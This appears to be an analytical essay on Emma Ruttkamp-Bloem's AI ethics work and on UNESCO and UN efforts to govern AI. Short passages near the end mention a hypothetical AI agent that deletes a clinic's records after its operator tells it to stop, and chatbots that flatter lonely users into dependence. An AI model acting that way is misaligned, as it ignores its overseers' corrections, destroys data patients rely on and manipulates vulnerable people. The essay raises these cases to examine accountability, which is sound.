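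The paper draws on two alternatives. The philosopher Andy Clark argues that minds can extend into objects, so that a notebook may be part of a forgetful man's memory. Peter-Paul Verbeek and Olya Kudina study how technologies change what people notice and value. Verbeek's best-known example is the ultrasound scan, which presents the fetus as a possible patient and gives parents decisions that earlier generations never had to make. The paper uses these ideas to develop the notions of "extended moral agency" and "moral affordance". In psychology, an affordance is an action that an object makes possible, such as pulling a handle. A moral affordance is presumably a feature of a technology that makes a morally important act or judgement easier or harder.

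This matters for human oversight, one of the Recommendation's ten principles. The clinicians in Nairobi who use AI Consult remain in charge of their patients, but its warnings influence which symptoms they check twice, so they don't judge the tool independently. If policymakers accepted the paper's criticism, they would set standards for how the warnings are designed as well as requiring a human to sign off.

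The criticism applies to the Recommendation too. Governments kept the language of human control and refused to call AI systems "socio-technological". But they had a decent reason to be cautious. Courts need to hold someone responsible, and a manufacturer could use the idea that agency is spread across people and machines to spread the blame in the same way.

### Teaching people where they live

Ruttkamp-Bloem's preferred example of literacy work is Rwanda's digital ambassador programme. The government pays for graduate students and young entrepreneurs to teach digital skills in rural communities, in local languages and with locally relevant services and material. She also praises Data Science Nigeria for a primary school textbook that explains data through settings children know. Some governments already post technology ambassadors to Silicon Valley to look after their interests. In a footnote,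 she suggests sending such people to intergovernmental talks on AI as interpreters between cultures.

African governments seem to share her priorities. In a 2021 UNESCO survey, 32 countries asked for help building human and institutional capacity for AI, while 21 asked for help setting standards, which are mainly what a text like the Recommendation provides.

Digital literacy is only the beginning of AI ethics literacy, though. A farmer who has learned to apply for a loan by phone may not know that software scored the application, or that she can challenge the result. To find out whether ambassadors help with this, researchers could count how many people in a set of villages recognise an automated decision and know where to complain, before and after a visit, since the number of people trained would not show this.

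### Two tools for putting the text into practice

UNESCO responded to the gap between principles and practice mainly with two assessments, which it launched on 13 December 2022 in Prague, at its first Global Forum on the Ethics of AI. Ruttkamp-Bloem contributed to the instruments for applying the Recommendation, according to her AIES biography, but they are official UNESCO products.

| | Readiness assessment | Ethical impact assessment |
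|---|---|---|
| What it covers | A whole country | One AI system |
| Who carries it out | UNESCO with the government and a local partner | The organisation that plans to buy, build or use the system, mainly public bodies |
| What they examine | Law, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and infrastructure | Whether AI is needed, who could suffer harm, and how the system fares on each of the ten principles |
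| What they produce | A national report with recommendations | A record of likely harms and of steps to prevent them |

According to UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology*, both are meant to examine and strengthen laws, policies and institutions, and to bring AI systems into line with the Recommendation. UNESCO staff turned the Recommendation's broad headings into concrete indicators for the readiness assessment, with guidance from a group of outside experts.

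This tool is close in spirit to dynamic ethics. States had asked for help finding their position "at specific moments of their readiness trajectory", which implies that the position will change. A single report soon goes out of date, so a country would have to repeat the exercise to benefit from that idea.

In India, for example, UNESCO prepared the AI readiness report with the government's IndiaAI Mission and the law firm Ikigai Law, after consulting more than 600 people from government, universities, business and civil society, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI* (2026). UNESCO and the information technology ministry launched the report at a summit there.

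The reports record some shortcomings, even though a government that helps to write its own assessment has an interest in the result. OECD's *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026), a database entry that a Cambodian official contact submitted, praises the country's work on new laws but also reports that it has no final national AI strategy.

Around 2024, about 50 countries, 14 of them in Latin America, were working with the readiness assessment, though not all of them had finished it. Chile had published the first report, and those of Uruguay, the Dominican Republic and Cuba were forthcoming. India and Cambodia have since produced theirs.

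Each ethical impact assessment concerns a single system, so counting countries makes little sense. The number of systems that public bodies changed, delayed or refused to buy after assessing them would be a much better measure of conduct than the number of national reports.

### Chile and South Africa

Chile is UNESCO's favourite example, and the one in which an assessment most plausibly led to government action. UNESCO hired a Chilean consultancy, Foresight, which worked directly with the government and finished the assessment in under a year. In May 2024 the government published a revised national AI policy and sent an AI bill to Congress, and UNESCO presented both as following its recommendations.

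The order of events fits that account, but the bill had other influences too. Chile had adopted its first AI policy in October 2021, a month before the Recommendation, so the government was already interested. The bill sorts AI systems by risk and bans those whose risk is unacceptable, which is much closer to the European Union's AI Act than to anything in the Recommendation. The assessment may have affected the timing and helped officials argue for a law, but the legal design came largely from Europe.

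Chile's bill was still before Congress at the end of 2025, and if it passes, the law will still have to be enforced. To show that the Recommendation changed conduct in Chile, one would have to trace its influence to a company or agency that altered a system because of the law. The published policy and the bill are early steps in that process.

South Africa was at an earlier stage when Chile's bill was in Congress. Its communications department published a national AI policy framework in August 2024, as a preliminary step towards a full policy. The framework covers skills, infrastructure, ethical guidelines, fairness, transparency and cultural values, all of which have counterparts in the Recommendation. But some of its headings, such as "professional responsibility", are closer to those in a 2020 Harvard survey of AI principles from around the world. Officials had many similar lists to borrow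 from by then, so it is hard to tell how much of any one policy's wording came from UNESCO.

Ruttkamp-Bloem's own country was slower than Chile even though it has plenty of the expertise she describes, including the national research network where she leads the ethics group. This is a little awkward for her theory. Individual knowledge evidently does not become policy unless a government has the time and political will to use it.

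### What an index can measure

The Global Index on Responsible AI is the most systematic attempt to check whether countries act on the Recommendation. Its first edition, in 2024, covered 138 countries and concluded that having AI governance did not guarantee responsible AI. Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026) set out the method for the second edition in *Global Index on Responsible AI*. The second edition derives its indicators partly from the Recommendation.

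The index has 38 indicators. Researchers look for evidence of government policy on 17 topics, such as children's rights, human oversight and public procurement. On each topic, they consider both frameworks (policies on paper) and initiatives (what the government has set up). They add evidence about civil society's involvement, and data from other sources on background conditions such as the rule of law, the cost of devices and the share of low-carbon energy. They deduct points if they find that a government has deployed AI systems with unacceptable risks.

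Separating frameworks from initiatives improves on counting strategies, but it still measures effort more than results, since a government can run an ineffective training programme. The deduction comes closest to measuring conduct, because it concerns what governments do to people with AI. But it depends on what researchers can discover, so a government that hides its surveillance well may escape it.

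Adeleke and colleagues also match their indicators to the Recommendation's ten principles and eleven policy areas. All but two of these, health and international cooperation, have at least one indicator. The omission of international cooperation is unfortunate given Ruttkamp-Bloem's argument about Africa, because that part of the Recommendation deals most directly with what richer countries should do for poorer ones. A rich country could score well on the index while giving no help to other countries.

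A score also can't show why a country improved. A country gets credit for a new rule on impact assessments whether UNESCO, the EU or a domestic scandal prompted it. Background conditions such as peace and the rule of law have causes much older than AI policy. Comparing the two editions won't explain the improvement either, because the researchers changed both the indicators and the scoring between them.

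A fairer test would compare countries that completed a readiness assessment early with similar countries that started late, using the same indicators before and after. The test would still be imperfect, because governments that volunteer early are probably already keener on regulation. But it would be better evidence than a list of countries that have adopted policies with wording similar to the Recommendation's.

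### Companies, and the departure of the United States

Many critics of AI principles think the weak point is the private sector. *How AI tools can—and cannot—help organizations become more ethical* reports the ethicist Thilo Hagendorff's argument that principles are "essentially weak" because nobody can legally enforce them against a company whose AI does harm. *Ethics dumping in artificial intelligence* adds that vague principles can serve as an "ethics buffer", which lets organisations signal good intentions while leaving users to protect themselves.

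These criticisms concern AI principles in general, but the first clearly applies to the Recommendation. The Recommendation gives a person no way to sue a company, and the governments that negotiated it weakened the passage on business responsibility. UNESCO's answer is that states are responsible for enforcement. When it explained why it created the readiness assessment, it called for "capable governments" as well as developers who are accountable for putting people before profits. UNESCO has also approached companies directly, and in February 2024 eight of them, including Microsoft, Lenovo and Mastercard, signed an agreement to apply the Recommendation in their work. The companies were promising to regulate themselves, so the agreement alone does not answer Hagendorff's criticism.

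Ruttkamp-Bloem answers that people inside and outside companies need the skills and habits to hold one another to account. This is a sensible addition to law, since regulators often depend on employees who are willing to speak up. It would be a weak substitute for law, because employees who speak up can lose their jobs. Ruttkamp-Bloem's recent emphasis on resilience is more open to the complaint about burdens on users. Teaching people to cope with harmful products is useful, but the manufacturer is in a much better position to prevent the harm.

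The United States, which has the most powerful AI companies, is also leaving UNESCO. It was not a member when the Recommendation was adopted, rejoined in July 2023, and announced in July 2025 that it would withdraw again at the end of December 2026. The withdrawal does not change the Recommendation's legal force. The text never bound American companies, and other governments can still write its principles into laws that apply to those companies in their own markets. But UNESCO will lose about 8% of its budget, some of which might have supported assessments in poorer countries, and the United States will no longer be expected, as a member, to report on what it has done to apply the Recommendation.

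## The UN advisory body and her case for global rules

UNESCO is one of many UN agencies that deal with AI, and it has no authority over the others. In October 2023 the UN's Secretary-General, António Guterres, convened the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the UN advisory body) for a year to work out how countries should govern AI together. According to the United Nations, its 39 members came from 33 countries and were chosen from more than 2,000 nominations. The United Nations lists Ruttkamp-Bloem as a member alongside academics, Singapore's chief AI officer and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI.

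In December 2023 the members published the *UN Secretary-General’s AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, which set out five principles: AI governance should include everyone, serve the public interest, develop in step with data governance, be universal and adaptable, and rest on international law, especially human rights law. The members then held more consultations, including 18 "deep dives" with over 500 experts, and released their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, on 19 September 2024.

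They called it a majority consensus and did not expect every member to endorse every point, so neither report can be read as a statement of Ruttkamp-Bloem's own views. She has publicly supported the fifth principle, however, telling TUM IEAI in April 2024 that the body had made it "very clear" that international law was the bottom line for any governance of AI.

### Counting who takes part

For the final report, the body looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles, a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven, while 118 countries had joined none.

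| UN regional group | Countries in none of the seven initiatives |
|---|---|
| Africa | 48 of 54 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 of 54 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 of 33 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 of 23 |
| Western Europe and others | 0 of 29 |

The first figure is less informative than it seems, because the G7 has only seven member countries and no other country could have joined all seven initiatives. The figure of 118 is more informative, but it leaves out regional initiatives, the Recommendation and two General Assembly resolutions on AI. It measures exclusion from groups that richer countries mostly set up for themselves. Carme Artigas, the body's co-chair, went too far when she said in UN News' *The UN’s role in setting international rules on AI* that all earlier discussions had taken place within a few companies and governments of the Global North. Ruttkamp-Bloem had already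 chaired a discussion that was not limited to them.

### Seven recommendations and no agency

The body recommended that the UN set up:

1. a scientific panel of independent experts, to report every year on what AI can do, what risks it brings and what remains uncertain;
2. a policy dialogue, where governments and others would meet twice a year to compare their rules and share news of serious AI incidents;
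3. a standards exchange, to keep a register of definitions and technical standards, since standards bodies disagree about what words such as "fairness" mean;
4. a capacity development network, linking centres that offer training, computing power and data to officials, researchers and entrepreneurs;
5. a global fund, to help pay for computing, data and models in countries that can't get them any other way;
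6. a data framework, with common principles for training data and model agreements for sharing it across borders;
7. an AI office in the UN Secretariat, to support the other six and advise the Secretary-General.

None of these would bind a government or a company. Artigas had told an audience in Dubai early in 2024, "Whatever we do must be binding, otherwise it makes no sense," TIME reported. The body considered an international AI agency but did not recommend one, partly because large institutions are hard to build. The members wrote that AI might need "harder functions" such as verification and enforcement if the risks became more acute.

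The advisory body's members were also modest about what the fund could achieve. None of the world's 100 largest computing clusters capable of training large AI models was in a developing country, and they thought it unrealistic to promise poorer countries access to machines that even rich countries struggle to buy.

### Why she wants global rules

Months before she joined the body, Ruttkamp-Bloem set out her own case in a set of workshop slides, *The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2023). She listed the downsides of company self-regulation: human rights violations, bias, lost privacy, disputes over who owns data, and "ethics blue-washing", or misleading claims about one's own ethics. The leaders of a 2026 UN conference on AI had just as little faith in self-regulation, according to The Stack. These objections support regulation by law, but national law might be enough to meet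 them.

The slides also show AI research and development concentrated in the United States and China. More recent figures support this, although which country leads depends on the measure. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that China holds 69.7% of AI patents and the United States 14.2%. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing capacity of the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%. Tanzania can regulate how a hospital in Dodoma uses an American model, but it has almost no influence over how the developer trains it.

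This concentration also makes global rules harder to achieve. The United States and China could protect a great many people by reaching an agreement without the other 191 member states, while a treaty that both refused to sign would leave most of the industry uncovered. So her case for including every country has to rest on reasons other than effectiveness.

One of her arguments for global rules is that AI puts the whole world at risk. She draws on the German sociologist Ulrich Beck, who argued that modern dangers cross every border and reach even future generations. She told TUM IEAI that when people promise to leave no one behind, they usually picture the poor of the Global South, but people in the North are at risk too, and even one place without protection is a problem. The argument is convincing for dangers that cross borders, such as AI-assisted fraud, which criminals could commit against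 Germans from any country that doesn't prosecute it. It is less convincing for a biased loan system in Lusaka, which mostly harms people there.

Ruttkamp-Bloem's best reason for making the rules global is that some people have no other protection. That includes the borrower in Lusaka, if her own government can't or won't help. However, *Promoting and Advancing Human Rights in Global AI Ecosystems* (Kriebitz and Corrigan, 2025) points out that human rights law mainly governs states. The borrower would need somewhere outside her country to take a complaint, and none of the advisory body's seven recommendations provides that.

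She also bases her argument on age. Africa has the youngest median age of any continent, and young Africans will live with the rules governments are now making for much longer than the negotiators will. In her slides she warned that growing inequality will make people less willing to follow the rules, and gave the power of African youth as an example. Somebody has to speak for future generations, but she does not say who. Inviting more countries would help only if their delegates cared about the young, and governments led by older people do not always do so.

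### What ethics can do that law cannot

Ruttkamp-Bloem told TUM IEAI that AI ethics is soft law and that in some cases it can't do for governance what human rights law can. In her view, ethics should provide the first warning when a technology threatens people's rights, often before any court has considered the matter. It should also provide the reasons people are owed protection.

In the same interview she separated the "what" of AI ethics (its principles) from the "how" and the "why", a distinction she made again in her 2025 keynote abstract. In the interview, the "how" is technical, such as testing an algorithm for bias, and the "why" concerns human agency, people's ability to direct their own lives. TUM IEAI's *The right to mental integrity* describes a talk in which she defended a right to be free from manipulation and linked it to Articles 18 and 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human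 Rights, which protect freedom of thought and expression.

A companion chatbot might flatter a lonely man so that he keeps talking to it. The "what" might be the principle of human oversight, and the "how" might be a test that measures how often the chatbot agrees with false statements. A company could pass that test and still design the product to make him dependent. Asking why anyone should care suggests that he is losing the ability to judge things for himself, and points to other remedies, such as limits on how the company may reward engagement. Tanner and colleagues report that the UN's scientific panel has since documented links between flattering chatbots and severe mental health harms.

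Ruttkamp-Bloem argues that people have "ethical entitlements" that place positive duties on everyone involved with AI, including companies. A positive duty requires action, such as checking a product for manipulation, rather than only restraint. Human rights law already places positive duties on states but mostly doesn't bind companies directly, so her main addition is to extend these duties to companies. This fills a real gap, but people can't enforce an ethical entitlement in court, and companies can ignore it until a legislature acts.

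Ruttkamp-Bloem has said less about AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI systems from causing accidents or escaping human control. In the abstract of an undated talk, *What gives the Ethics of AI its Bad Name?*, she proposed distinguishing ethics from safety "but at the same time connect[ing] it" to safety discussions. Researchers in the two fields have often been at odds. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) distinguish four ways of handling this tension: open confrontation, ignoring each other, coexisting separately, and "critical bridging", in which both sides work on shared problems. They favour bridging, which is consistent with her proposal.

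If an AI agent deleted a clinic's records after its operator told it to stop, for example, the clinic would need answers to the questions of both safety researchers and ethicists. Safety researchers would ask why the agent disobeyed and how to prevent a repeat. Ethicists would ask who owed the patients protection and who should have been able to refuse the system in the first place.

### Does soft law delay hard law?

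The objection that vague principles give companies an "ethics buffer" also applies to states, which can sign agreeable principles instead of binding rules. The international lawyer Thomas Burri similarly complains in *The New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence* that "fuzzy ethics" seep into domestic law and sideline international law.

Defenders reply that soft law often comes first and hard law follows. BIICL's *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance* traces several requirements of the EU's AI Act to ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote in 2019. The Council of Europe also did extensive soft-law work before opening its AI convention for signature in September 2024. But European institutions already had the power to turn guidelines into law, and the AI Act fits Burri's complaint as well as the defence. Ethics became law in Europe without a global treaty,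 and the borrower in Lusaka gained little. Even hard law can be delayed, as when the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months.

People who want binding rules disagree about when to push for them. Yuval Shany, who proposes an international bill of rights for AI, recommends soft law for now. Kriebitz and Corrigan want a convention as soon as possible and present a draft that would ban some harmful uses and set up enforcement. The Responsible AI Network – Africa, which Ruttkamp-Bloem represents in South Africa, supported their paper, but that does not commit her personally to the convention.

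The objection doesn't apply to Ruttkamp-Bloem's own position, because she puts law above ethics and never offers one as a replacement for the other. It does apply to states that praise the Recommendation and then do nothing. Critics also tend to overlook an advantage of soft law. Governments will sometimes accept stronger wording when it can't bind them, as they did in the UNESCO talks. Their response to a proposed treaty would make it clearer whether they were preparing for binding law or avoiding it. Ruttkamp-Bloem would have a better answer to the critics if she said how long they should wait for such law.

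### Her 2024 warning about human-level AI

In the same April 2024 interview, she said the biggest misconception about AI was that it was already at human level or very close. She called this belief "exceptionally dangerous" and thought it pressured companies and universities to adopt AI.

She was right that AI had not reached human level. Nearly a year later, in March 2025, METR, a group that measures AI capabilities, estimated that even the best models could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour only half the time. Her view that human-level AI was not close now looks wrong, at least for software and mathematics. In November 2026 METR reported that public models could manage tasks of up to 27 hours by the same standard, and that they usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation. The month before, OpenAI's models had proved a conjecture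 about waves that had been open since 1991. The UN's scientific panel said the complexity of AI tasks doubles every four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), and METR's latest figure is about 3.6 months. Her warning would now be wrong about a lot of skilled work, though not about every human ability.

She used African schools as an example of the harm. She had heard many people say that generative AI would improve African education. She replied that rural children might not have access to it, that its answers were often poor, and that children might have no teacher to guide them.

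Better models have weakened the second of these points but not the other two. Okolo and Raji cite figures showing that 37% of Africans use the internet, compared with 67% of people worldwide, and that about 70% of children in low- and middle-income countries can't read and understand a simple text by the age of ten. Those children couldn't read or check a model's answer, however good it was.

The lack of teachers could instead be a reason to use AI tutors, since an imperfect tutor may be better than none, and only classroom trials can settle that. It is also doubtful that harmful use stems from a belief in human-level AI. An education minister might buy a chatbot knowing it is worse than a teacher, because it is cheaper. Her advice to provide teachers and connections first would be sound in either case.

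### The panel and the dialogue

The UN has acted on the first two recommendations. World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology, on 22 September 2024, three days after the final report came out. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026 for three years. In *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*, Guterres said there were more than 2,600 candidates. The members come from all five UN regions. According to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*, they include people from Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda; Iran, Japan, Pakistan, Singapore and South Korea; Mexico and Saint Kitts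 and Nevis; Latvia, Poland and Russia; and France, Germany and the United States. South Africa's member is Vukosi Marivate, a professor at the University of Pretoria.

The vote was 117 to 2, with Paraguay and the United States against. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. China raised no objection and urged the panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue.

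Negotiators found it easier to include experts from poorer countries than to agree on how much say those countries' governments should have. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated for 134 developing countries, recalls that his bloc wanted governments to have a larger role in guiding the panel and nominating its members. The Global North refused, fearing political interference. Everyone agreed to keep the panel at a distance from the technology industry, but four of its 40 members work mainly for large American tech companies.

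The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Its members argued that the AI divide is about who can influence the technology's development as well as who can use it, which is close to Ruttkamp-Bloem's view. They made no policy recommendations, to avoid politicising the evidence. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who build and train it. This omission matters for anyone who, like Ruttkamp-Bloem, wants companies to have duties, because duties have to be assigned to someone. In September the panel devoted its first thematic brief to the risk of losing control of AI agents.

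The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that delegations came from 163 countries. That is far more than had joined any of the seven initiatives the advisory body counted. In the consultations beforehand, governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

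The United States sent a working-level official, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. It has put more effort into Pax Silica, its own partnership on supply chains for chips, AI and minerals, which had 24 signatories by the summer. China takes part in the UN process but is also founding a World AI Cooperation Organization, which will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. In July, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Ruttkamp-Bloem identified these two countries as dominant, and each is gathering a smaller group around itself, a pattern the advisory body had hoped to end.

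Requests for funding for poorer countries were still mostly unmet. The co-chairs' summary of the Dialogue records calls for more investment in computing power, data and skills. South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked in *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) for commitments "backed by financing & measurable progress". Neither the panel nor the Dialogue is responsible for providing that money. The advisory body had wanted governments to meet twice a year, but the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.
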